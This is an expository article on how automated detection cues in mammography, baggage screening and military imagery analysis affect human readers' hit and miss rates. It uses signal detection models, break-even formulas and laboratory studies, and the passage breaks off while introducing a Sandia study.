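# Automated detection cues and missed targets in imagery analysis

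## Automated detection cues and how missed targets are counted

Automated detection cues are marks that software (the detector) places on an image to show the person searching it (the reader) where a target may be. Radiologists use them on mammograms, security officers on X-rays of bags, and imagery analysts on photographs and radar images from aircraft and satellites. The software is called computer-aided detection (CAD) in medical papers and automatic target recognition (ATR) in military papers, or automatic target cueing if it marks places without naming what is there. Cues can help readers find the targets that the detector marks, but they can also make readers more likely to miss uncued targets, which are real targets that the detector did not mark. Measuring either effect requires tracking the detector's errors and the reader's errors separately, because both can make errors on the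 same image.

### One image, three vehicles

Suppose an analyst opens a satellite image of a valley with three military vehicles. An automated detector has drawn three boxes, two around vehicles and one around a farm shed. The analyst confirms the two vehicles, dismisses the shed and closes the image. The third vehicle, beside a line of trees, has no box, and the analyst does not report it.

The detector scored how closely each place in the image resembled a target, then drew a box wherever the score passed a threshold someone had set. The two boxed vehicles are hits, the third vehicle is a miss and the shed is a false alarm. A low enough threshold would also box the third vehicle, along with more sheds, boulders and bright patches of ground. Reducing misses without adding false alarms requires a detector whose scores better separate vehicles from background.

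See, Davis and Kuperman (1997), in *Automatic Target Cueing and Operator Performance with Enhanced APG-70 Synthetic Aperture Radar*, tested a real arrangement much like this one. Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) makes images from radar echoes, and untrained people find them hard to read. The images showed a Scud missile launcher, a truck that resembled it and a communications van. The detector used one threshold for the whole collection and marked between 0 and 51 regions per image. The researchers showed operators only the four highest-scoring regions, because earlier work suggested that operators would not tolerate more than four false alarms. This cap acts as a second threshold, which is stricter on cluttered ground because four bright trees can outscore a launcher and keep it from being shown as a cue.

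The analyst in the valley example is scored separately, with two hits, one miss and no false alarms. The detector has the same hit rate, two thirds, but only by coincidence. If the analyst had spotted the third vehicle, the analyst's hit rate would have been 100% and the detector's would still have been 67%. A study of cues therefore needs to score the detector alone, the analyst without cues, and the two working together.

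The term "sensitivity" is easy to misread in published papers. As Wolfe (2016) points out in *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*, psychologists use it for the ability to tell targets from non-targets, while medical papers use it for the hit rate. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004) used two definitions in *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*. For readers, sensitivity was the share of cancers they recalled for further tests, so a reader who recalled a woman with cancer because of a harmless spot elsewhere would still score a hit. For the software, it was the share of cancers it marked in the right place.

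### No marks, or marks in the wrong place

A detector can miss a target by marking nothing or by marking only other places. Alberdi and colleagues counted these failures separately. Of the 30 cancers in their test set, the software marked 10 correctly. It put no marks on the films for 9 and marked only the wrong places for the other 11.

The distinction matters because a reader may assume that an unmarked image contains no target, whereas misplaced marks draw attention to the wrong spots and give the reader something to check and dismiss. Alberdi and colleagues suspected that, with software that marked so many healthy films, readers learned more from the absence of marks than from their presence. Treating an unmarked area as empty is a form of over-reliance, which means following the detector when it is wrong. Spending less time on unmarked films can still be reasonable if they nearly always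 turn out healthy, although readers will occasionally miss a target as a result.

When the analyst missed the third vehicle, the boxes were elsewhere in the image, and two of them were correct. People who have found one target are less likely to report another in the same image. Radiologists named this "satisfaction of search", on the theory that searchers stopped because they were satisfied with their first find. That theory did not hold up as a general explanation, and many psychologists now prefer the neutral term "subsequent-search miss". So the analyst might have missed the third vehicle because of the boxes or because they had already found two. Only a comparison with the same image without boxes could show which.

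Analysts probably see images with misplaced marks far more often than images with no marks, because in a scene covering many square kilometres, some roof or rock will usually score above the detection threshold.

### Hit rate and cue precision

The detector's hit rate is the share of targets it marks. Cue precision, which some military studies call reliability, is the share of its marks that fall on real targets. The two can differ widely, mainly because of prevalence, the share of images that contain a target.

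Alberdi and colleagues cite an evaluation in which their software marked about 90% of cancers and averaged 2.06 marks per case. Wolfe gives a rate of three or four cancers per 1,000 women screened in North America. The mammogram rows below apply those figures to 10,000 cases, with one correct mark for each cancer detected. The last row uses four cancers per 1,000. The radar row counts only the launcher as a target.

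| Images | Targets | Targets marked | Detector's hit rate | Marks shown | Cue precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The analyst's valley | 3 | 2 | 67% | 3 | 67% |
| Radar experiment | 180 | 120 | 67% | 720 | 17% |
| Mammograms, half with cancer | 5,000 | 4,500 | 90% | 20,600 | 22% |
| Mammograms, ordinary screening | 40 | 36 | 90% | 20,600 | 0.2% |

The two mammogram rows describe the same software at the same threshold. In a test set where half the cases have cancer, more than one mark in five is correct. In ordinary screening, a reader would check about 570 marks for every cancer marked. Counting a correct mark on both X-ray views of each cancer would double the precision, but it would still be below half a percent. These figures are for software from around 2000 and would differ for a newer detector, but low prevalence reduces the precision of any detector that makes false alarms.

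Prevalence also changes the reader. People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which is the low-prevalence effect.

### Discriminability and criterion

A reader can raise their hit rate just by reporting more items. Signal detection theory separates this willingness to report from the ability to tell targets from non-targets. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) gives the standard formulas. The theory assumes that each item produces some amount of evidence in the reader's mind, which varies from item to item but is higher on average for targets than for non-targets. The reader reports a target whenever the evidence exceeds a criterion.

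Discriminability, d′, is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. The criterion measure, c, is the distance of the reader's criterion from the midpoint between them:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

H is the hit rate, F is the false-alarm rate, and z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0. Stanislaw and Todorov work through an example with a hit rate of 0.9332 and a false-alarm rate of 0.3085, which have z values of 1.50 and −0.50, so d′ is 2.00 and c is −0.50. c is negative for readers who report targets readily and positive for cautious readers.

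If the same reader becomes more cautious, moving c to +0.50 while d′ stays at 2.00, the false-alarm rate falls from 31% to 7% and the hit rate falls from 93% to 69%. Misses more than quadruple, although the reader discriminates as well as before. Cues could affect either discrimination or caution. A box may draw the reader's eyes to a faint vehicle and so improve discrimination, while the lack of a box may lead the reader to require more evidence before reporting anything there.

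The formulas require a false-alarm rate, which depends on a count of non-targets, and there is no way to count the non-vehicles in a valley. See and colleagues required observers to click on the launcher in every image, and calculated d′ as though the three vehicles were the only possible choices. The observers could click anywhere, so the d′ values depend on a convenient assumption. Wolfe describes a branch of the theory that uses the number of false alarms instead of a rate, for images in which one reader may score a hit, a miss and a false alarm in the same image. The basic theory also assumes that evidence varies equally for targets and non-targets, an assumption that Stanislaw and Todorov call particularly suspect.

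### Kinds of miss and the timing of cues

Researchers use eye tracking to divide misses into three kinds. In a search error, the reader never looks at the target. In a recognition error, the reader looks at it for less than about half a second. In a decision error, the reader looks at it for longer but rejects it, as when an analyst studies a vehicle in a treeline and takes it for a bush. According to Wolfe, researchers have traditionally found the three about equally common in bone, breast and lung images.

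A box on a target most obviously prevents search errors, but the lack of one could contribute to any of the three types of error. Alberdi and colleagues thought that some readers cut their search short on unmarked films, and that others noticed an abnormality but dismissed it because it was unmarked. They recorded readers' decisions but not their eye movements, so they could not tell which happened more often.

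Cues can also reach the reader at three points:

- **Before the search.** The detector filters a large collection, and the reader sees only the images or areas that it selects. A target in a discarded image is lost however good the reader is.
- **During the search.** Boxes are on the image from the start, as in the radar experiment, where observers could also switch them off.
- **After the search.** The reader looks unaided first and then consults the marks. This was the instruction to the mammogram readers in the study by Alberdi and colleagues, though an instruction does not guarantee that a hurried reader keeps to the order.

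### What an average can hide

See and colleagues showed 12 observers the same 180 radar images with and without boxes. The observers located the launcher in 79% of images in both conditions, but their success on the images with boxes varied with which vehicles the boxes covered. These images fell into three equal groups. Observers found the launcher 71% of the time where the boxes missed all three vehicles, 80% where they covered the launcher and the truck, and 88% where they covered all three.

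The arithmetic is general. The overall change in the hit rate equals the change on cued targets times their share of all targets, plus the change on uncued targets times theirs. If a detector marks 90% of targets, a gain of 2 percentage points on those cancels a loss of 18 points on the rest. The better the detector, the more easily a severe loss on uncued targets disappears into the average. (Whether the gain outweighs the loss in a particular system is a question for models of search.)

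However, the fall from 79% to 71% is only a rough estimate of harm, because the 79% comes from all 180 images without boxes rather than the 60 on which the detector failed. Those 60 may have been harder or easier to begin with. In images without boxes, observers found the launcher every time on open ground but 61% of the time beside the treeline. A fair estimate compares the same images with and without cues, group by group.

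In a British breast-screening trial, 50 readers each judged 180 cases, 60 of them cancers, both with and without CAD. The trial found no significant average effect of CAD. Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013), in *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions*, reanalysed the data and found effects in opposite directions. With CAD, the six most discriminating readers' hit rate on the 15 difficult cancers fell by 14.5 percentage points, while the other 44 readers' hit rate on the 45 easier cancers rose by 1.6 points.

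That split is by the difficulty of the cancers and the skill of the readers, not by cue. The software marked 37 of the easier cancers and only 4 of the difficult ones, so the pattern is consistent with missing marks causing harm. But Povyakalo and colleagues found no significant effect when they divided the cancers by whether the software had marked them correctly, and they drew the group boundaries after seeing the results. The six readers were also picked for their high scores without CAD, so they would tend to score somewhat lower on any second reading. Povyakalo and colleagues argue that this had little influence, but with so few readers, the 14.5-point figure still calls for caution.

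### Why use evidence from radiology and airports

Few experiments have tested cues on trained imagery analysts. There are far more in radiology and airport screening, where the core task is similar. A person searches a still image for something important, ambiguous and often absent, while software marks likely places. Some search habits also carry over between groups. Wolfe reports that laboratory volunteers, radiologists, readers of cervical smears and newly trained airport screeners all missed more targets when targets were rare. These similarities are a reason to expect effects in the same direction among analysts, but not of the same size, because the jobs differ in at least four ways.

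Prevalence is very low in breast screening, and real threats are very rare in baggage. For imagery analysts, prevalence depends on the assignment. An analyst monitoring a known vehicle depot expects vehicles in nearly every image, but one searching a desert for a hidden launcher may go through many empty images.

The images also differ in size. A mammogram case in these studies has four images, and a bag fits on a screen. The radar images that See and colleagues used covered only about 600 metres of ground, whereas the same type of radar can map an area 80 nautical miles across. An analyst has to pan and zoom across a large scene, and may never view parts of it at a useful magnification. Radiologists who scroll through stacks of chest scans have a similar problem. Wolfe saw signs that search errors account for a larger share of their misses than with flat images, perhaps because they overestimate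 how much they have covered.

Staff in clinics and airports get partial feedback at best. Breast screening programmes can count some misses afterwards by having experts re-read the earlier films when a cancer appears between screening rounds. Reviews cited in *Variable size computer-aided detection prompts and mammography film reader decisions* found visible signs on the earlier films in 16% to 27% of such cases. An imagery analyst who overlooks a mobile launcher may never learn of the miss, since the launcher can drive away within minutes of firing. Miss rates from real operations are therefore minimums, because they leave out targets that nobody ever finds.

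Analysts also look for a wider variety of targets than mammogram readers, who look mainly for a few kinds of abnormality, or airport screeners, who have a longer list of weapons and explosives. An analyst's targets can include trucks, aircraft and fresh earthworks, and they change with the assignment. A detector trained on vehicles will not reliably draw a box around a new trench, however low its threshold. Expertise does not guarantee that an analyst will notice what the detector misses. When Wolfe and his co-workers put a picture of a gorilla into chest scans, 20 of 24 radiologists searching for lung nodules failed to report it.

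## Models of search with an imperfect detector

Models of search quantify how strongly a missing detector mark suggests that no target is present. They also provide a standard for how closely a reader should follow the detector and show when cues will raise the total number of targets found.

### What a missing cue should tell the reader

Suppose 10 of 1,000 satellite images contain a target, and a detector flags 90% of the images with a target and 20% of the others.

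| Images | Number | With a target | Chance of a target | Odds against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,000 | 10 | 1% | 99 to 1 |
| Flagged | 207 | 9 | 4.3% | 22 to 1 |
| Unflagged | 793 | 1 | 0.13% | 792 to 1 |

A flag multiplies the odds that an image contains a target by 4.5 (90% divided by 20%), but most flagged images still contain no target. The lack of a flag divides the odds by 8 (80% divided by 10%), so with this detector it is stronger evidence than a flag. The 793 unflagged images still contain one of the ten targets, though, and a reader can distinguish that image from the rest only by what is visible in it.

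### Separate criteria for cued and uncued places

The contingent-criterion model describes how a reader could combine the detector's output with their own view of the image. Bartlett and McCarley (2017), in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, trace it to work by Robinson and Sorkin in 1985. The detector judges first. The reader then applies a low criterion where there is a cue and a high one where there is none. Meyer and Kuchar (2020), in *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids*, give the best setting for each:

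β = U × (1 − p) / p

Here p is the chance of a target given the detector's output, and U is the harm of a false alarm divided by the harm of a miss. The reader should report a target only if what they see is at least β times as likely to come from a target as from an empty image. If the two errors are equally harmful, β is 22 for a flagged image and 792 for an unflagged one. Changing U would change both values, but β would still be 36 times as high for an unflagged image, regardless of the reader's skill.

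The criterion measure c equals the natural logarithm of β divided by d′. *Calculating Optimal d’ for Aided Conditions*, a supplement to an experiment on diagnostic aids, gives the resulting hit rate for reader and detector together:

H = s × Φ(d′/2 − c₁) + (1 − s) × Φ(d′/2 − c₀)

In this formula, s is the detector's hit rate, c₁ and c₀ are the reader's criteria with and without a cue, and Φ converts a position on the normal curve into a proportion. The same formula gives the false-alarm rate when the detector's false-alarm rate replaces s and −d′/2 replaces d′/2.

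Suppose the reader has a d′ of 2 and a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm. This weighting exactly offsets the rarity of targets, so the unaided reader has a neutral criterion.

| | Without detector | Flagged images | Unflagged images | All images, with detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best criterion, c | 0 | −0.75 | +1.04 | varies |
| Reader's hit rate | 84% | 96% | 48% | 91% |
| Reader's false-alarm rate | 16% | 40% | 2% | 10% |

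With the detector, this reader finds more targets and raises fewer false alarms, but misses about half of the unflagged targets, compared with about one in six before. The reader is making the best possible use of the detector, so the extra misses do not come from inattention or misplaced trust. To demonstrate over-reliance, a study would therefore have to show that the hit rate on unflagged targets falls by more than the detector's accuracy justifies.

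Real readers rarely shift their criteria by the right amount. Meyer and Kuchar calculated that a reader who shifts too little performs much as they would alone, and one who shifts too much performs much like the detector alone, which is worse than having no help if the detector is weaker than the reader. Even a perfect shift may help only a little. A reader and a detector that each have a d′ of 1 can reach about 1.3 together, but a detector with a d′ of 0.5 raises the same reader only to 1.08.

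In the experiments that Meyer and Kuchar review, people generally gave too little weight to good aids and too much to worthless ones. Researchers have also found that people shift their response criteria too little in military target detection. *Leaving money on the table* (2025) tested 127 people and found that their use of an aid fell furthest short of the optimum when the aid was most reliable and the task hardest. This is evidence of under-use rather than over-reliance, but most of these tasks showed participants the information they had to judge, and few required a search in which they could fail to look at the target.

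A shift in criterion also does not prove that readers work as the model describes. Bartlett and McCarley point out that any tendency to agree with the aid would produce such a shift. A reader who tossed a coin to settle every disagreement with the detector would report more targets where there were cues, without changing how much evidence they required. In Bartlett and McCarley's experiment, volunteers judged whether patterns of dots were mostly blue or mostly orange, with help from an aid that was right 93% of the time. Their performance came closest to the two least efficient of seven models. The contingent-criterion model is more convincing as a standard of good performance than as a description of what readers do.

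### Deciding when to stop looking

In a large image, a reader also has to decide how long to search. *Avoiding potential pitfalls in visual search and eye-movement experiments* (Godwin, Hout and colleagues, 2021) describes how people usually search. They look at objects one after another, favouring those that resemble the target, until they find it or decide that it is absent, and they leave some objects unexamined. Quitting models add a threshold for giving up. *Varying target prevalence reveals two dissociable decision criteria in visual search* (Wolfe and Van Wert, 2010) concluded that prevalence changes both this threshold and the criterion for each object, so that people searching for rare targets give up sooner and demand more evidence before judging an object to be a target.

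It makes sense to search an image for somewhat less time when the detector hasn't flagged it. Suppose that every 10 seconds of looking finds half of the remaining targets, and that a reader stops when another 10 seconds would have less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding one. For the 1,000 satellite images, the reader should spend 60 seconds on each image without the detector. With it, they should spend 80 seconds on each flagged image and 30 on each unflagged one. They would find about 9.8 of the 10 targets either way, but the total time would fall by a third, from about 17 hours to 11. The chance of missing an unflagged target would rise from 1.6% to 12.5%.

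Finding a target early can shorten a search. If images seldom contain two targets, an analyst who has found one has little to gain by continuing. But military vehicles often travel in groups, so finding one should make an analyst expect more. An analyst who had learned when to stop from images with single targets would stop too soon when vehicles are grouped.

Cues could trigger either kind of early stop. An unmarked image gives the reader less reason to keep searching, and a correct box gives the reader an early find. Even a wrong box might cut the search short, because it is conspicuous. A conspicuous but irrelevant item makes people quicker to answer that a target is absent and more likely to miss one that is present. In *Emphasizing responder speed or accuracy* (Lawrence, Cochrane and colleagues, 2023), stressing speed or accuracy changed the size of this effect but did not eliminate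 it.

Early quitting probably doesn't fully explain why people miss rare targets. In *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2024) cite an eye-tracking study in which people never inspected 76% of the targets they missed, which seems to support early quitting. They had people watch for letters drifting continuously across a screen, with no "absent" response to end the search. Rarity reduced the hit rate about as much as it did with still displays. It also reduced the hit rate when people searched the same displays for two kinds of letter, one present 10% of the time and the other 40%. A single quitting threshold should have affected both letters equally.

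Becker and colleagues suggest that rarity instead raises an activation threshold, which is roughly how much an object must resemble the target before people inspect it. If the absence of a cue has the same effect, a reader could spend as long as usual on an unmarked image and still pass over its faint objects, so the problem would not show up in viewing times.

### When cues raise total hits

Whatever the mechanism, cues help on balance if the targets gained outnumber the targets lost. Let h₁ and h₀ be the aided reader's hit rates on cued and uncued targets, and b₁ and b₀ the unaided reader's hit rates on the same two groups. The detector cues a share s of all targets, so the total hit rate with cues is s × h₁ + (1 − s) × h₀. This is higher than the unaided rate when

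s(h₁ − b₁) > (1 − s)(b₀ − h₀)

If cues help a reader find the targets they mark but make the rest harder to find, the share of targets the detector must cue for the reader to break even is the loss divided by the sum of the gain and the loss. Suppose an unaided reader finds 70% of both groups, and cues raise this to 80% for cued targets but lower it to 40% for uncued ones. The gain is 10 points and the loss is 30, so the detector must cue 75% of targets for the reader to break even. If it cues 90%, the total hit rate is 76%, 6 points higher than without cues. If it cues 60%, the total is 64%, 6 points lower.

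A small experiment shows how much the break-even point can depend on the type of cue. Mbithi, Warren and colleagues (2025), in *Early quitting in visual search*, had volunteers look for a T among Ls. Without cues, the volunteers found 66% of the targets. With a red circle around one letter, they found 92% when the circle marked the target and 50% when it marked another letter. The circle therefore breaks even at a detector hit rate of 38%. A red cross shown at the letter's location before the display appeared did less harm when wrong (56%) but helped much less when right (72%), so it needs a better detector to break even, with a hit rate of about 63%. These figures come from an undergraduate conference abstract that compared separate groups of volunteers, so they are better as an illustration than as estimates for any real system.

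Two of the formula's inputs are easy to get wrong. The targets a detector misses are often hard for people too, so b₀ is usually lower than b₁. If the unaided reader in the first example found only 45% of the uncued targets, the loss would be 5 points rather than 30, and the break-even point would fall to 33%. The aided hit rates also depend on the detector. Readers who learn that it rarely misses may search unmarked areas less, which would lower h₀ as s rises. A value of h₀ measured with one detector may therefore not hold after an upgrade.

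The formula also leaves out false alarms and reading time, and it weights all targets equally. With a detector that cues 90% of targets, the 6-point gain in the first example would disappear if each uncued target had three times the weight of a cued one.

### Overlays and filters

An overlay puts marks on images that the reader can still search in full. A filter shows the reader only the flagged images, so h₀ is zero and the total hit rate is s × h₁, which can never exceed s. With the satellite images, even a perfect reader using the filter would find at most nine of the ten targets.

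For a reader who finds 80% of cued targets and 40% of uncued ones, the overlay gives a total hit rate of 76% and the filter gives 72%. But the filter cuts the number of images to search from 1,000 to 207. If the reader spends some of the saved time on the flagged images and finds more than about 84% of the targets in them, the filter gives the higher total hit rate. The choice depends on how scarce the reader's time is and how much extra searching improves their hit rate.

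Bartlett and McCarley describe two simple rules that mark the extremes. Under the "both" rule, a target is reported only if the reader and the detector both flag it, as with a filter. A reader who finds 70% of targets and a detector that finds 90% will together find 63% under this rule, assuming that their errors are independent. Under the "either" rule, a flag from one is enough, and they will find 97%. This describes an overlay whose reader reports every cue as well as anything they spot alone. The "either" rule also produces more false alarms. With a reader who wrongly reports 10% of empty images, it produces about 277 false reports from the 990 empty images, compared with about 20 under the "both" rule.

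An overlay becomes a filter if the reader never looks outside the boxes. The people who set the detector's threshold should know whether readers use the overlay this way in practice, because a filter generally needs a lower threshold than an overlay. With a filter, an extra false alarm means one more look for the reader, but the reader never sees a target that the detector discards.

### Is it rational to neglect unmarked areas?

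Alberdi and colleagues raised this possibility after their readers did badly on cancers the software had not marked. They noted that research on warning systems does not always treat a failure to act as an error when no warning was given, since ignoring unannounced hazards can be worthwhile on balance.

In the satellite example, if a one-minute look finds 70% of the targets present, finding one target takes an average of 33 minutes among flagged images and 19 hours among unflagged ones. An analyst with a backlog should therefore start with the flagged images and may reasonably never reach the others. *No stone unturned*, a study of searches in which people have to handle objects, uses foraging research to make the related point that exhaustive checking for rare targets is not the best use of effort.

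But some targets are worth 19 hours of searching. The analyst should search all 793 unflagged images, even though 792 of them are empty, if a missed launcher could lead to a missile strike, but not for a routine count of trucks. Meyer and Kuchar's calculations also assume that the person deciding whether to search has the same payoffs as the organisation, which is unlikely if managers judge analysts by how many images they clear.

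*When Should a Decision Maker Ignore the Advice of a Decision Aid?* (2013) makes a stronger case for neglect. It argues that weighing an aid's advice is worthwhile only if the user can recognise when the aid is likely to be wrong. Otherwise, the user would do better to routinely accept or ignore the advice. Analysts can often recognise likely errors. A vehicle in plain view without a box is evidence that the detector has failed, and an analyst who knows that the detector was trained on vehicles can search for trenches unaided. This supports selective neglect, with analysts spending the saved time where the detector is weak.

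The argument also assumes that the missing mark is new information. A truck under trees may be faint to both reader and detector, in which case the lack of a box partly repeats what the reader has already seen. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) models people who count such shared evidence twice. In the model, if a person gives the software full weight and already holds more than half of its evidence, a more capable system can make the person and software together less accurate. The paper tests this model on people answering multiple-choice questions with chatbots. These people gave the software only about a quarter of the weight it deserved. Double counting is a plausible risk in image search, but these data do not show it.

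Rational neglect of unflagged images also depends on error rates that may change. If snow or a new type of vehicle cut the detector's hit rate from 90% to 50%, unflagged images would contain a target five times as often as before. If prevalence rose from 1% to 10% and the detector stayed the same, 1.4% of unflagged images would contain a target, compared with 1% of all images before the rise.

Readers may not notice such a change. In the study by Alberdi and colleagues, the software missed two thirds of the cancers, compared with about a third in an earlier trial with the same readers. Of the ten who returned a questionnaire afterwards, four thought it had missed the same proportion as before, and five thought its marks had been more useful. Peltier and Becker (2017), in *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance*, explain why experience may not correct this. In an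 influential model of when people stop searching, they learn to search longer when they discover that they have missed something, but in real work they often never find out.

Unlike tumours, military opponents can adapt to the habits of the people searching for them. An opponent who learns that analysts skip unmarked areas has a reason to hide vehicles from the detector, so this neglect can lower s. In the overlay example, a fall in s from 90% to 50% would reduce the total hit rate from 76% to 60%, below the 70% the reader achieved unaided.

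Checking a random sample of unflagged images makes hiding less worthwhile and gives some warning of it, though the warning can be slow to come. Suppose the opponent's camouflage leaves only four of the ten targets flagged. An analyst who spends a minute on each of 80 randomly chosen unflagged images has about a 35% chance of finding at least one of the other six. After three such batches of 1,000 images, the chance that the analyst has found none is still about one in four.

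## Laboratory experiments on rare targets and failed cues

In real work, targets are rare and detectors sometimes fail to mark them, so it is hard to tell whether rarity or a failed cue led an analyst to miss a target. Laboratory experiments can vary target frequency and detector failures separately. Most use volunteers with little training, because measuring how often people miss rare targets takes thousands of images.

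### How rarity raises misses

*Low Prevalence Search for Cancers in Mammograms* (Kunar, Watson and colleagues, 2017) describes the best-known experiment on rarity, by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005). Volunteers looked for a tool in grey images of overlapping, semi-transparent objects. They missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and up to 30% when only 1% did. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* lists later experiments that found the same pattern with letters, road hazards, baggage images, mammograms and skin lesions.

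The evidence from clinics is less consistent. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe added 50 mammograms with cancers to a screening service's ordinary workload, and readers missed more of them than when cancers were common. But Gur and colleagues found that prevalence had little effect on how well readers detected a range of abnormalities. Their measure of performance, like d′, does not depend on how cautious readers are, so it would not have shown a change in caution alone.

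Some misses in the laboratory occur because people who press "absent" hundreds of times in a row sometimes press it after seeing the target. When Kunar and colleagues let volunteers correct their last answer, misses of rare cancers fell from 18.5% to 10.2%. Volunteers missed only 0.7% of common cancers, so most of the effect of rarity remained. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Wolfe and his co-workers tried seven remedies, including forcing people to slow down and having them search in pairs. Only mixing in bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, and it also increased false alarms.

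### Mammograms with correct, wrong and missing boxes

Kunar and colleagues then added cues. They pasted masses onto normal mammograms and tested 24 untrained volunteers in each of five experiments. Some groups never saw a cue. For the others, 60% of the images with a mass had a red box over it, 20% had a box in the wrong place, and 20% had no box. About a quarter of the healthy images also had a box, so when cancers were rare, fewer than 5% of the boxes marked a cancer.

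In the first two experiments, volunteers looked for a single cancer they had already seen. In the later ones, they looked for any of eight masses, four cancerous and four benign. "Common" in the table means that half the images contained a target. "Rare" means that 2% did in the single-cancer experiments and 4% did in the eight-mass experiments.

| | Cancers missed, common | Cancers missed, rare | False alarms, common | False alarms, rare |
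|---|---|---|---|---|
| **One cancer** | | | | |
| Never cued | 0.7% | 10.2% | 0.6% | 0.2% |
| Box on the cancer | 0.1% | 5.6% | – | – |
| Box in the wrong place | 2.5% | 14.8% | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| No box on this image | 1.7% | 25.8% | 0.8% | 2.0% |
| **Eight masses** | | | | |
| Never cued | 8.5% | 20.0% | 10.8% | 13.1% |
| Box on the cancer | 2.1% | 3.0% | – | – |
| Box in the wrong place | 24.8% | 24.4% | 45.6% | 47.0% |
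| No box on this image | 13.5% | 16.3% | 27.4% | 32.2% |

When the single cancer was rare, a correct box roughly halved the misses, but volunteers missed a quarter of the cancers the detector failed to mark. Overall, they missed 11.5% of cancers with the boxes and 10.2% without them. By the break-even formula, the detector would have needed to mark about 69% of the cancers, instead of the 60% it did mark, to avoid increasing the overall miss rate.

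Some of those extra misses were reasonable, because an image without a box was less likely to contain a cancer. A reader who was as good as the never-cued group and adjusted perfectly to the missing box would have missed about 17% of these cancers. The volunteers missed 26%, which suggests over-reliance. However, false alarms on unboxed images rose from 0.2% to 2.0%, and they would have fallen if the volunteers had only become stricter. Tiredness or boredom may explain part of this, since the cued volunteers searched 5,000 images for rare cancers and the never-cued group searched 1,000. The harm from wrong boxes is less certain, because the rise from 10.2% to 14.8% is about the size of its standard error.

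When volunteers had eight masses to look for, the boxes halved overall misses of rare cancers, from 20% to about 10%, but false alarms on healthy images nearly tripled, to about 36%. The cued volunteers had become more willing to report a mass anywhere, which may be why they missed fewer cancers on unboxed images than the group that never received cues.

Another group searched the same images with common masses only and had far lower false-alarm rates, at 11% with a box and 7% without. Its members missed 17.7% of the cancers when the box was in the wrong place and 14.6% when there was no box, compared with 8.5% for the never-cued group. Searchers who adjusted perfectly to the missing box would have missed about 19%, so the 14.6% miss rate is not a sign of over-reliance. Such large differences between groups doing the same task also mean that comparisons across these experiments are rough.

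Volunteers answered only "present" or "absent", so someone who mistook the boxed patch for a mass scored a hit even if they never saw the real one. The miss rates for images with wrong boxes are therefore too low, perhaps much too low for the group that reported a mass in nearly half of the boxed healthy images.

Wrong boxes also affected how people judged the masses they did report. Of the cancers they reported, volunteers in that same group correctly called 60% cancerous when the box was elsewhere and 74% when there was no box. Kunar and colleagues suggest that people assumed a mass outside the box was harmless. People may also have made some of these errors by mistaking the boxed patch for the target.

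### Warning people that the software errs

Kunar and Watson (2023), in *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection*, tested whether a warning would make people rely less on the cues. They ran three experiments with 40 volunteers each. Half read a message about the cues' benefits, and half read a warning about their drawbacks.

A mild warning that an incorrect cue was likely to make people miss a cancer had no measurable effect. A stronger warning said that the cues were often incorrect and told people to ignore them. When half the images contained cancers, volunteers who read the stronger warning missed fewer cancers outside a wrong box and raised fewer false alarms on boxed healthy images. Both differences were about 0.7 standard deviations. These volunteers still found as many of the correctly boxed cancers, so they had evidently not ignored the boxes entirely.

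When cancers appeared in only 10% of the images, the strong warning reduced false alarms on boxed images by nearly one standard deviation, but did not reduce misses. It did not reduce misses on unboxed images at either prevalence. Even after the strong warning, volunteers raised more false alarms on healthy images with a box than on those without one. Time pressure probably wasn't the reason, at least when cancers were common, since volunteers had ten seconds for each image and took less than two on average.

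The evidence that the warning reduced misses is weak. By the researchers' own calculation, the data were only about twice as likely if the warning worked as if it did not. There was also no group with a neutral message, so the praise may have made one group more reliant rather than the warning making the other less so. (Kunar had earlier tried a different remedy, showing the cues only after a first search.)

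### Does a false cue make people stop early?

A cue might do harm just by being conspicuous. In experiments Moher published in 2020, people had to say whether a vertical blue bar was present among tilted ones. On half the trials, one tilted bar was large and red and appeared a tenth of a second after the others. Becker, Moher and colleagues (2025) report in *Salient distractors influence information accrual rather than quitting threshold in visual search* that the red bar raised misses from 8.8% to 12.6% and shortened the time people took to answer "absent" from 1,451 to 1,380 milliseconds. Moher concluded that people were giving up sooner.

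Shaikh, Mbithi and colleagues (2025), in *Distractor avoidance and early quitting in visual search*, repeated the experiment in a laboratory with 40 people, and misses rose from 4.2% to 6.5%. The volunteers looked at the red bar less often than at the other bars, so it did not cause the extra misses by holding their gaze. Lawrence, Paas and colleagues (2023), in *Delayed onsets are not necessary for generating distractor quitting thresholds effects*, found that people still quit early when the conspicuous item appeared with everything else, as a detector's box usually does, instead of later. But the effect disappeared in another experiment when the red bar was no larger than the others.

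Unlike the red bar, a false cue gives readers a reason to inspect it and usually surrounds something that looks like a target. That resemblance could reverse the bar's effect. When Becker, Moher and colleagues made the large red bar vertical, like the target, people took longer to answer "absent" and, in one of two experiments, missed fewer targets. The researchers suggest that a conspicuous item gives people a burst of evidence for "absent" if it looks like the background and for "present" if it looks like the target.

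In the mammogram experiments, when the single cancer was rare, Kunar and colleagues' volunteers took longer to dismiss a healthy image with a box (748 milliseconds) than one without (669 milliseconds), so the response times do not show simple early quitting. The volunteers may have spent the extra time on the box and searched the rest of the image less, but response times alone cannot show that.

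A wrong cue can still make people miss more targets, and the effect seems to depend on how much they trust the cues. They tend to stop searching early after a wrong cue if the cues are usually right, but not if the cues are usually wrong. The risk from a false box may therefore depend on how accurate the detector has been as well as on how bright the box is.

### Mock detectors at Sandia National Laboratories

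In *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making*, Matzen, Gastelum and colleagues (2024) at Sandia, a US government laboratory, directly varied how well the detector performed. Online workers looked for a T among similar letters with off-centre crossbars. Each image had ten letters on a cloudy background, and most images contained a target. Without help, people found about 74% of the targets.

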